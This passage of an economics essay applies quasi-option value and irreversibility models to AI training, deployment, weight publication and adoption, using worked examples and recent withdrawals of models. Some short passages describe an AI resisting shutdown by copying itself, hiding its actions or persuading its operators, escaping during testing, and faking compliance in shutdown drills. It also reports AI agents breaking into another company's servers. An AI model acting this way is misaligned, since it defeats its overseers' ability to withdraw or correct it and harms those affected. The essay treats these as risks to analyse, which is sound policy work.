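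In simulations that vary dislike of risk and reluctance to shift consumption between periods separately, they find that this exception comes from the reluctance, not the dislike of risk. The published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), keeps the exception. They call the case somewhat special, since analysts usually add up the benefits of an investment over time. That describes project appraisal fairly, but it is less convincing for a whole society's consumption, because with ordinary utility functions this reluctance is strong exactly when γ is above 1, and much of the range of published estimates is above 1.

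The chance to learn does favor caution for the developers in the previous section's launch example, who add up payoffs and do not mind when the gains arrive. If they could launch half the system now, worth 10, and decide about the other half after perfect tests, worth 36, they would get 46. That is more than the 20 from launching everything now but less than the 72 from waiting, so waiting is still best. The option to launch only part of the system would matter if they learned something from the part they launched.

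### Finding oil by drilling for it

In 1984 the economists Miller and Lad pointed out that what a planner learns may depend on what she extracts. As Graham-Tomasi explains their point, nobody can find out much about the size of an oil field under a wilderness without opening up some of the land. By contrast, researchers can find out what a wild plant is worth without building on its habitat. A. Myrick Freeman argued, also in 1984, that when development is the source of the information, development can have a quasi-option value of its own.

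Take the numbers from the launch example, with plenty of oil in place of a controllable system and too little in place of an uncontrollable one, which would mean spoiling the wilderness for nothing. Surveys from outside reveal nothing, so waiting is worth only 12. But drilling on a tenth of the land, at a tenth of the gain or loss, reveals the truth. The planner then develops the other nine tenths, at the later value of 90 for the whole field, only if there is plenty of oil, which gives

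0.8 × (10 + 81) − 0.2 × 30 = 66.8.

That is better than developing everything now, which is worth 20, and better than leaving the land alone. The chance to learn gives her a reason to take an irreversible step, since the lost tenth of the wilderness can't be restored. If outside surveys could reveal the truth, waiting would be worth 72 and she would have no reason to drill early.

The argument holds only if the small step is informative about the large one and leaves something to decide. If an exploratory well showed only what lay directly beneath it, the planner would lose 6 on average in spoiled land and learn almost nothing about the rest of the field. A planner who must develop all or none of the field will learn how much oil it held too late to use that knowledge there.

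In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) write the general correction to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis as the value of what the planner will learn if she acts, minus the value of what she will learn if she does not. In the 1974 case, acting makes information useless, so the correction always favors waiting. When acting produces better information and some of the decision remains open, the correction can favor acting.

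### When precaution is irreversible too

The same paper is about a kind of irreversibility that comes from inaction. Nutrients from sewage feed algae in a lake, and the algae may persist after the sewage stops because the nutrients recycle through the algae and the sediment. Trout may never return if another fish has taken their place. Caution here means building a treatment plant. Fisher and Hanemann argue that the authorities can always resume polluting later if the lake turns out to have been in no danger. Although the authorities could do that, they could not get back the money they spent on the plant.

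Climate policy has the same problem on a larger scale. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, identifies two conflicting reasons for restraint. A government may want to allow fewer emissions today because it cannot remove the gas later, or to invest less in pollution control because it cannot recover the investment if the danger proves small. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, includes both in a model in which a government chooses when to adopt a policy with sunk costs, and delay causes permanent damage.

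A small example shows how to weigh the two effects against each other. Suppose warming is equally likely to prove severe or mild. Cutting emissions now costs 40 and prevents damage of 100 if warming is severe and none if it is mild. A government that waits will find out which it is and can then make the cut for 40, but some warming will be unavoidable by then, so the late cut prevents only 70 of the 100.

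If the government can't learn more, it should cut now, which is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. If it can learn, it can wait and cut only if warming is severe, which is worth 0.5 × (70 − 40) = 15. The table also covers the cases where either loss is reversible, so that a late cut could still prevent the full 100, or the government could recover its 40 after learning that warming is mild.

| What cannot be undone | Cut now | Wait and learn | Better choice |
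|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | no difference |
| Only the warming | 30 | 15 | cut now |
| Only the spending | 10 | 30 | wait |
| Both | 10 | 15 | wait |

When only the warming is irreversible, this is the 1974 result, with prevention as the cautious step. When only the spending is irreversible, the same reasoning supports delaying prevention. When both are irreversible, the government compares the average loss from waiting with the average loss from cutting now. If it waits, there is a 0.5 probability of damage of 30 that it can no longer prevent, an average loss of 15. If it cuts now, there is a 0.5 probability that it wastes 40, an average loss of 20, so it should wait. If a late cut prevented only 50, the average loss from waiting would be 25 and the government should cut at once.

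Fisher and Hanemann's correction gives the same answer for the case with both. The information is worth 15 to a government that has waited, because without it the government's best choice would be to do nothing. It is worth nothing to a government that has already spent the money. The prospect of learning therefore reduces the advantage of cutting now over waiting by 15, from 10 to −5.

The answer also depends on how a modeler represents the second irreversibility. Kolstad assumes that society must control at least as many emissions in each period as it did in the one before. Gollier and colleagues note that under this assumption precaution is no longer the best policy in his model. Irreversibility in emissions would constrain policy only if society wanted to emit a negative amount, which they think is unlikely ever to happen. They see a more serious danger in emitting too much now and having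 to cut emissions very sharply later.

Sometimes it is not clear which choice keeps options open. Narain and colleagues describe a firm that must buy its machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm can produce the widest range of output by owning few machines. Otherwise, it needs to own many. Advice to "stay flexible" is therefore no use to the firm until it knows how easily workers can replace machines.

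In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the logic of quasi-option value and thinks that regulators who lack information should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent irreversible harm later. But he points out that precautions also bring irreversible losses. Society cannot recover what it spends on them, and they may cause permanent harm, for instance if people die while regulators hold back a product that would have saved them. Regulators therefore have to ask how large the irreversible losses are on both sides, not just one, and how likely new information is to show that accepting each was a mistake.

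### Would this have forbidden the industrial revolution?

Critics of option-value arguments sometimes object that following them would have meant stopping the industrial revolution. Industrialization changed nearly every part of life, no country could have chosen to reverse it, and nobody in 1780 could have predicted the outcome. If large, uncertain and irreversible changes should wait, industrialization should have waited too, yet most people alive today have reason to be glad it did not.

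The objection is a good one against the rule that large changes should wait, but it is much weaker against the economists' rule. Under that rule, the reason to wait depends on how much people stand to lose, how much they will learn by waiting and how much the delay will harm them. A planner in 1780 would have learned little by waiting, because she had no research program that could have shown what a century of steam power would do to wages, cities or the air. Her position was close to that of the developers whose tests catch nothing, who should launch at once. Delay would also have done a lot of harm by keeping several generations poorer.

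Industrialization also happened in small steps. One mill could fail or poison a river while people in the next town watched and decided whether to build their own. People learned much of what they knew about factories from the ones already built, just as the oil planner learns from her first wells. A general delay would have cut off that source of knowledge.

None of this proves that industrializing was the right decision given the evidence at the time. A risky decision can turn out well and still have been a bad one, so someone who thinks industrialization risked a disaster that never came can say that caution would have been reasonable. But she would need to explain what people could have learned during the delay and how they would have used it. Supporters of delaying advanced AI need to explain the same things, but they can give a different answer if laboratories can learn in a few years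 the kind of thing that steam engineers could not have learned in advance.

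## Which steps in building and releasing AI cannot be undone?

In the 1974 models, everyone knows which act destroys the forest, but building and releasing an AI system takes several steps, some much easier to reverse than others. An argument for delay based on irreversibility has to identify the step that cannot be undone.

| Step | What someone would have to do to undo it | What could remain afterwards |
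|---|---|---|
| Training | Delete the weights | Know-how and any stolen copies |
| Internal use | Cut off the company's staff and automated tools | Code, research and newer models made with its help |
| Access through the company's servers | Switch off the service | Whatever users have already obtained from it |
| Publishing the weights | Find and delete every copy | Copies on private machines |
| Reliance by firms and schools | Rebuild the old way of working | Gaps in skills, staff and records |
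| Ability to resist being shut off | Overpower the system | Possibly all the harm it could do |

### Before outsiders have access

Training produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers who hold the only copy can delete it, but they will still know what they learned by training the model, and they cannot stop rivals who have heard of the result from trying the same thing.

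A company can also stop using a model internally at any time, but undoing the work the model has already done is harder. If staff have used it to write code or train its successor, and it later proves untrustworthy, they have to check that work or throw it away. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would address this step by keeping a new model out of the work on the next ones.

### Switching off a model that people use

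Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that called the model about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

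The suspension was reversible too. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique that had worried the government in over 99% of cases.

This is good evidence that a company can quickly withdraw a model running on its own servers, even when it disagrees with the order. It is weak evidence about uncontrollable systems, because nobody had claimed that Fable 5 was out of Anthropic's control. The government was worried about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards that Amazon researchers had used to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Switching the model off could not undo those findings, but that probably mattered little if Anthropic is right that several less capable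 models could find the same flaws.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT with no notice period (Willison 2025). Users protested, and by August 12 every paying user had the old model back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the sudden removal of models that people depended on in their work a mistake, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI could restore the model because it had kept the weights.

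The same episode shows that users can make a technically simple withdrawal hard to sustain. OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT only on February 13, 2026. By then just 0.1% of users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), but a petition to keep it reportedly drew more than 20,000 signatures. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* also cites a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University of nearly 1,500 posts about the first removal. More than a fifth of the users referred to the chatbot as a companion. A company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would have a better reason to hold firm, but it would face similar pressure from people who did not believe the model was dangerous.

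Some of GPT-4o's supporters now want OpenAI to publish its weights. The Chinese-language article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal to release only the finished model, without its training data or methods. Once the weights were published, OpenAI could not take the model away from these users again.

### Publishing the weights

Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, so deleting it did not undo the release.

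Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints, Joe Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). People can run a published model on their own hardware and remove its safety restrictions. By contrast, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could ban the accounts of people who had used its hosted models in ways that might support biological weapons development.

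Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because others can keep copies and run them without the developer's control, which also has benefits. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit such models, partly because defenders need them.

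Publishing a model cannot be undone, but it is not necessarily a mistake. A weak model does little damage even if copies last forever, and people stop using most models when better ones appear. The case for delaying publication is strongest for a model that could do great harm if people misused it or nobody controlled it.

### When firms and schools come to depend on it

UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that some businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, had to stop a software project because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at it. These users had relied on Fable 5 for only three days, so going back was an inconvenience. It would be harder for a firm that has relied on AI for ten years, because it may no longer employ anyone who can do the work without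 it.

Some effects of AI on schools could also be hard to undo. Joshua Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, notes that students already use language models to complete exams and assignments. A school could ban these tools in a day, but its students could not quickly make up the writing practice they had missed. Gans compares AI with social media, which he thinks is so widespread that regulators have no simple way to address its possible harm to children.

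Reliance on AI grows through the choices of many separate firms and schools, so it has no launch date that a government could postpone. It also makes other steps harder to undo. A company can still switch off its servers, but doing so causes much more harm if hospitals cannot work without them.

### A system that resists

The steps described so far are hard to undo because of copies, habits and money. An AI system might itself prevent people from undoing its release, for example by copying itself to other computers, hiding its actions or persuading its operators to leave it running. To do this, it would need both a tendency to resist and the ability to succeed.

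A system could escape before anyone releases it. Developers give models access to computers during training and internal use, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a public release to reach another company's servers. If a system became able to escape during testing, a delay that began at release would come too late.

### Which step should wait?

Suppose the developers from the launch example can first offer their system through their own servers. This brings the same benefits as a launch, and they can withdraw the system without loss. Whether they offer it or wait, they will know by the second period whether it is controllable. If it is not, they withdraw it before it does any harm. Offering it now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, compared with 72 for waiting, so they should do so.

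Learning the truth is worth 60 to the developers whether they offer the system now or wait, so the prospect of learning gives no reason to delay a step that people can completely undo. This holds only if the system does no harm before the developers withdraw it. If an uncontrollable system did more than 40 in harm by then, waiting would be better.

Quasi-option value therefore favors delaying the irreversible step itself. If that step is publishing the weights, developers can train a model, test it and perhaps offer it on their servers while keeping the option not to publish, so the case for stopping training runs today needs a further argument. Bostrom similarly advises moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

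### When nobody knows where the point of no return is

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban must also cover steps before the point of no return, because nobody knows where that point lies. The economist Kip Viscusi analyzed a similar problem in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (1985), in which a planner does not know whether she will be able to reverse a decision.

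Suppose the developers would be unable to withdraw an uncontrollable system with probability q. Offering it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × q × 300 = 80 − 60q.

Waiting is still worth 72, since they will learn the truth before they offer it.

| Chance q that they cannot withdraw it | Offer it now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 72 | offer now |
| 0.05 | 77 | 72 | offer now |
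| 0.1 | 74 | 72 | offer now |
| 0.2 | 68 | 72 | wait |
| 0.5 | 50 | 72 | wait |
| 1 | 20 | 72 | wait |

When q is 1, this case is the same as the original launch. Waiting is better when q exceeds 8/60, or about 0.13, so a step that the developers could probably take back may still be worth delaying. Waiting prevents a loss only if the tests catch a dangerous system that the developers could not otherwise have withdrawn. So if the tests detect only a fraction s of uncontrollable systems, waiting is better when s × q exceeds 0.13. If s is a quarter, q has to exceed 0.53.

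Viscusi found that the initial decision changes if there is any chance that the planner will want to reverse it and be unable to. In the AI example, a small q reduces the value of acting now but does not change the decision, because the developers can only choose whether to offer the system. Viscusi's planner chooses the size of a policy, so even a small risk can make her choose a slightly smaller one.

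Delaying any step that might be irreversible, including training, therefore has some option value, which depends on both q and the size of the potential loss. If training has a 1% chance of being irreversible and delaying it again means giving up 8, the potential loss has to exceed 4,000, or forty times the gain from a controllable system, to justify the delay. People who think the danger is human extinction may put the loss much higher, and for them even a very small q is enough to justify delay.

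Not knowing where the point of no return lies does not make every step equally likely to cross it, though. Publishing the weights of the world's most capable model is presumably much more likely to cross it than a training run slightly larger than the last one. Tests may also detect less if the system does not exist yet, which lowers s. A supporter of an early halt therefore has to say how likely the step is to be irreversible and what people would learn by delaying it.

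Irreversibility can also favour acting sooner or on a larger scale. In Viscusi's analysis, a chance that the planner will be unable to scale a policy *down* calls for a smaller first step, while a chance that she will be unable to scale it *up* calls for a larger one. When both are possible, the best first step may be larger or smaller. Suppose q is 0.2, so that offering the system is worth 68 and waiting is worth 72. If there is more than about a one-in-eighteen chance that waiting closes the opportunity for good, the expected value of waiting falls below 68 and the developers should act now. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi 1988) adds that planners may also prefer a larger first step when every later expansion carries a fixed cost. For example, a company that had to pay for a new audit each time it admitted more users might admit more of them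 at the start.

### Making it easier to go back

Gans accepts that the unintended effects of AI may be hard to reverse, but does not conclude that its development should pause. He proposes running small-scale experiments to find harms early, and reforming institutions and infrastructure to make adoption easier to reverse.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who can find out whether AI is harmful only by adopting it. Whether she can reverse adoption may determine whether she should adopt AI at all. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, with probability 0.45, damage of 3 in each. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Full adoption is worth 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35 in the first period. If the planner can reverse it, she keeps AI in the second period only if it proves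 harmless, which adds 0.9 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.495. The total is about 0.15, so she should adopt AI everywhere at once. If she cannot reverse it, full adoption is worth about −0.67 over the two periods, and she should not adopt AI at all.

Gans suggests that governments could fund AI designs other than the dominant one, so that there is something to switch to if the dominant design proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped the technology at the expense of safety and efficiency. Alex Szabo, founder of the company TeakCharge, gave businesses similar advice after the Fable 5 suspension, telling UC Today that they should "plan a second model into the contract". Gans also proposes a library of documents with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could still recognize authentic historical records after convincing AI forgeries became widespread.

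Such measures are sensible for reliance on AI by firms and schools, where delay is a poor remedy because there is no single step to delay. They are less likely to remove the need for a delay before a dangerous launch. If better safeguards reduced q from 1 to 0.5, acting now would be worth 50 instead of 20, but waiting would still be worth 72. In this example, safeguards would make acting now the better choice only if they brought q below 0.13.

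An AI system that might resist control poses a further difficulty, since people may be unable to withdraw it precisely because it is dangerous. With most technologies, whether people can go back has little to do with whether the technology proves harmful. A school that wants to stop using a tutoring program faces much the same practical problems whether the program was bad for its students or merely disappointing. Suppose AI developers could always withdraw a controllable system but never an uncontrollable one. They could then reverse four launches out of five, yet launching now would still be worth only 20, because they would never want to reverse those four.

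The successful withdrawals of Fable 5 and GPT-4o are therefore weak evidence about q, the chance of failing to withdraw a system that is already uncontrollable. Developers could try to lower q by isolating the system, limiting its access to other computers and practicing shutdowns. But if a system could recognize a practice shutdown and hide its ability to resist, a successful drill would not show that a real shutdown would work. Gans's model does not cover this case. It is mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and it assumes that the planner knows before she starts whether adoption is reversible or irreversible.

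## Do we learn about AI's harms by waiting or by using it?

In the launch example, the developers wait because they will learn something from tests during the delay. If they could learn it only by launching, waiting would be worth 12 and launching now 20. Economists who have modelled how quickly a society should adopt AI make opposite assumptions about how its harms come to light. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assume that harms come to light as time passes, however many people use the technology, while Joshua Gans assumes that they come to light only through use.

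### If time alone reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology. A sector using the old technology produces Q<sub>O</sub> a year, which grows at rate g<sub>O</sub>. A sector that switches to the new technology produces αQ<sub>N</sub>, where Q<sub>N</sub> grows at the faster rate g<sub>N</sub>.

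The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a disaster. From then on, every sector that still uses it suffers damage of δQ<sub>N</sub> a year, which is at least as much as the sector produces. The planner would then like every sector to go back to the old technology, but each sector has a probability η of being unable to. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students. They make the damage grow with Q<sub>N</sub> because they expect a more capable technology to do more harm when people misuse it.

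Let μ be the planner's probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at the rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Each quiet year makes the planner a little more optimistic:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The number of sectors using the technology does not appear in this equation, so the planner would learn just as fast if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, though they think people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

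Before any disaster, a sector should switch only if

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) + (δ − α)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)].

The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, μλ is the chance that the disaster comes this year, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot go back to the old technology. The bracket is what the sector loses if it is stuck, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the damage in excess of what the new one produces. The planner discounts the future at the rate ρ, and dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows at the rate g.

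In this model, irreversibility is the only reason to delay. If every sector could always go back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one, whatever the chance of a disaster.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

When the new technology grows faster, a sector gains more by switching but also loses more if it cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the loss eventually grows more than the gain. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, she loses little by collecting them a few years later.

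In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. They try two growth rates for the new technology, 2.6% and 3.8%, based on forecasts by the consulting firm McKinsey and others of what AI might add to American growth. Both technologies start out equally productive. The probability of a disaster is 20%, the average wait for it is 20 years, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to go back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

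Suppose a disaster in some sector would do damage worth three times the sector's output, and 40 years have passed without one. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, it now produces 27% more than the old one. The expected yearly loss from getting stuck with it is 19% of the old technology's output, so the sector should switch. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, it produces about 105% more than the old one, but the expected loss rises to 172%, so the sector should keep waiting.

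Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the formula for the years in between.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
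| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology gets its first users after about 9 years instead of 18, but then spreads more slowly. For roughly the first two decades, optimal adoption is therefore slightly higher when growth is faster.

These results depend heavily on how patient the planner is. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, the present value of a constant share of the new technology's output takes almost 350 years to halve. With growth of 2.6%, it takes only about 50. In the faster case, a permanent loss is therefore far larger than the loss from a delay of several decades. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption falls to zero as the growth rate approaches the discount rate. A planner who cared less about output in the distant future would be less willing to wait.

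The results also depend on how the damage grows. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant as the technology improves, and adoption is then much quicker, with faster growth speeding it up. The same happens in sectors where the technology's output would still exceed the damage it did. They think damage that grows with capability is the more natural assumption for AI, which seems right for disinformation and cyberattacks. It is less obvious for harms like the loss of writing practice in schools, since a mediocre chatbot may be able to do a student's homework.

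The length of the wait depends on how quickly a disaster would show itself. If that took 5 years on average instead of 20, with everything else the same, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives full adoption after about 21 years at the slower growth rate and 25 at the faster one. They say the values in their model are hugely uncertain, and nobody has measured this average for AI.

Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the planner wants because they bear only part of the damage. In an example where each firm bears the square root of the damage to society, every sector would have switched after about 30 years at the slower rate and 40 at the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use by the difference between the damage to society and the damage the firm bears. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can ban the technology until a set date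 in the sectors where it could do the most harm. Their argument supports delaying AI longer in some uses than in others, but does not call for a general halt.

### If only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman mention that early adoption might help society learn and could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. Gans builds his model around that possibility. In the earlier example from his model, with a harm probability of 0.45, the planner should adopt AI everywhere if she can reverse adoption and nowhere if she cannot. The model also covers other probabilities and lets her adopt AI in only part of the economy. The benefit is b, the larger damage is d, the probability of harm is p and the second-period discount factor is β. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x.

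If the benefit is 1 and the damage is 3, a planner who could never learn anything should adopt AI everywhere when p is below one third and nowhere when p is above one third.

Now suppose that she learns through use and can reverse adoption at no cost. If she adopts AI everywhere, she gets b − pd in the first period and keeps AI in the second only if it is harmless. The total, b − pd + β(1 − p)b, is positive when

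p < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

With β at 0.9, the threshold is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. Between 0.33 and 0.49, she should adopt AI everywhere, but only because she will learn from it. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the threshold at 0.90, but the payoff in his proof gives 0.49.

If adoption is irreversible, a share x that adopts AI in the first period must keep it in the second. Suppose that the planner expands to the whole economy if she sees no harm and otherwise stays at x. Her expected payoff is then

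(x + β)(b − pd) + βp(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what she would get from the same plan without learning, and the second is the value of what she learns. She gains the second part only if AI is harmful, which has probability p, and using it reveals the harm, which has probability x. She then avoids a net loss of d − b on the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted it. The value of learning is zero when x is 0, because she has seen nothing, and when x is 1, because she has nothing left to decide. The same two limits applied to a planner who could learn by drilling for oil under a wilderness.

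The best first-period share is 1/2 + (b − pd)/(2βp(d − b)), capped at 1. In the example, she should adopt AI everywhere if p is below about 0.21, only partly if p is between about 0.21 and 0.375, and not at all if p is higher, because even the best partial plan then has a negative expected value. The January 2024 draft puts this upper limit at about 0.42. At that point, a first period without visible harm would still be just enough to persuade her to expand, but the plan as a whole has a negative expected value.

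| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by using, reversible | Learning by using, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | adopt everywhere | adopt everywhere | adopt everywhere |
| 0.25 | adopt everywhere | adopt everywhere | adopt in 78% of the economy |
| 0.30 | adopt everywhere | adopt everywhere | adopt in 59% |
| 0.35 | do not adopt | adopt everywhere | adopt in 46% |
| 0.45 | do not adopt | adopt everywhere | do not adopt |
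| 0.55 | do not adopt | do not adopt | do not adopt |

In the row for 0.35, the planner adopts AI in 46% of the economy and expects to lose about 0.02 in the first period. There is a 16% chance that she discovers harm and is stuck with it in that 46%. Otherwise, she lowers her probability of harm to about 23% and expands to the whole economy. The plan is worth about 0.09 in total, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

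When adoption is irreversible, learning by using makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder. The case for boldness is fairly weak in this example, because it applies only when p is between 0.33 and 0.375 and the plan is never worth much. When adoption is reversible, the case is stronger and the range of p is about four times as wide. Gans likewise concludes, in the abstract of the version he published in 2025, that learning by using generally favors faster adoption, and more so if people can reverse it.

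A lot depends on his assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to the scale of use. A trial covering 1% of the economy would then miss an existing harm 99 times out of 100. If such a trial always revealed whether AI was harmful, it would be worth about 0.58 to the planner when p is 0.35, compared with 0.09 for the plan in the table. She would then have no reason to adopt AI on a large scale just to learn about it.

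### What a laboratory can find out

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting AI. He regards Acemoglu and Lensman's model as an example. In this case, tests find harm, if it exists, at a rate s that does not depend on how many people use AI.

If adoption is reversible, such tests give no reason to delay, just as they gave none to developers who could withdraw their system without loss. If adoption is irreversible, the planner in the example should wait when p is above 1/(3 + 1.8s). This threshold is about 0.26 if the tests catch half of all harmful systems and 0.21 if they catch all of them.

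With p at 0.3 and irreversible adoption, her choices compare as follows.

| What the planner does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Waits and learns nothing | 0.09 |
| Adopts AI everywhere now | 0.19 |
| Adopts it in 59% of the economy and learns by using it | 0.28 |
| Waits for tests that catch half of all harmful systems | 0.36 |

Waiting for tests is better than learning by using if the tests catch more than about 35% of harmful systems. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore mostly about facts. When adoption is irreversible, someone should favor delay if they believe laboratories can find most of the relevant harms, but not if they believe laboratories would miss most of them.

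Gans thinks that whether we need to use AI to learn about its harms depends on the kind of harm. Regulators already test medicines and building materials before approving them, and this works because these products behave in much the same way outside the laboratory. Tests work less well when harm comes from how people respond to a technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it. In schools, Gans expects that AI could make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short test would pick up only the early harms, and regulators might then hold back something beneficial.

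*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper for general readers, applies this to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. It bases the case for a pause on what people could learn during it. If they can't learn anything in that time, they have to push forward unless they are "really worried". That exception matters because, in Gans's own model, a planner who thinks harm is likely enough should refuse to adopt AI whether or not she can learn. Some opponents of superintelligence would likewise refuse a launch even if the choice were now or never.

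Preparing for harm also reduces the value of learning about it. Gans considers investments that would limit the damage, such as stronger cybersecurity or better support for people who lose their jobs. If the planner learns by using AI, these investments give her less reason to adopt it early, because finding out about the harm sooner prevents less damage. If she learns from laboratory tests and adoption is irreversible, they give her less reason to wait.

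### Trying it on a few people first

A small trial is an option between waiting and full adoption. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyze a developer who can release a system to a limited group before offering it to everyone. In their model, the chance that the trial produces useful information is (n/κ)<sup>α</sup>, where n is the number of users, κ is the number needed for certainty and α is a number below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is a half, 100 users give a 10% chance of useful information and 2,500 users a 50% chance.

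In their model, the first few users provide the most information, so some testing is always worthwhile when a system is too risky for full release, at least if a trial has no fixed costs. They recommend that a regulator either allow full release or cap the number of users, and then use the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Taxing developers for the harm they do would work less well, because a developer who believes his system is safe expects to pay little. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial.

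When release cannot be reversed, they conclude instead that the regulator should allow a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. This is because they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so a trial cannot inform any later decision. In Gans's model, the planner cannot withdraw AI from its first users but can still decide about everyone else, so a trial can be worthwhile. Which model fits depends on whether the harm from a small release stays small.

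Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, looks at a single firm deciding whether to deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. The firm does not know how good AI will be next year. If it deploys now, it pays a cost it cannot recover and earns money at once, but its system may capture only part of next year's improvement. If it waits, it can decide later with a better idea of what AI can do. A pilot also lets it decide later, and in the meantime its staff learn skills, such as preparing data and checking results, that make any later deployment more profitable.

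A pilot is better than waiting if it raises the expected value of the later decision by more than it costs. In one of Tewari's illustrations, a pilot costs 0.12 and is worth 0.117 after that cost, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying now. The pilot would beat waiting at any cost up to about 0.22. If the firm's system could capture 80% of next year's improvement instead of 20%, deploying now would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

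Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, and he describes his numbers as illustrative. His model leaves out harm to other people and assumes that a company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, so it does not show that trials are a good way to discover dangers. But two of its conditions also apply to trials of risky systems. A pilot is useful only if its lessons still hold when the company moves to a better AI model, and Tewari warns that a polished demonstration may teach a company almost nothing of lasting use. A pilot is also cheap only because the company can abandon it and lose no more than it spent.

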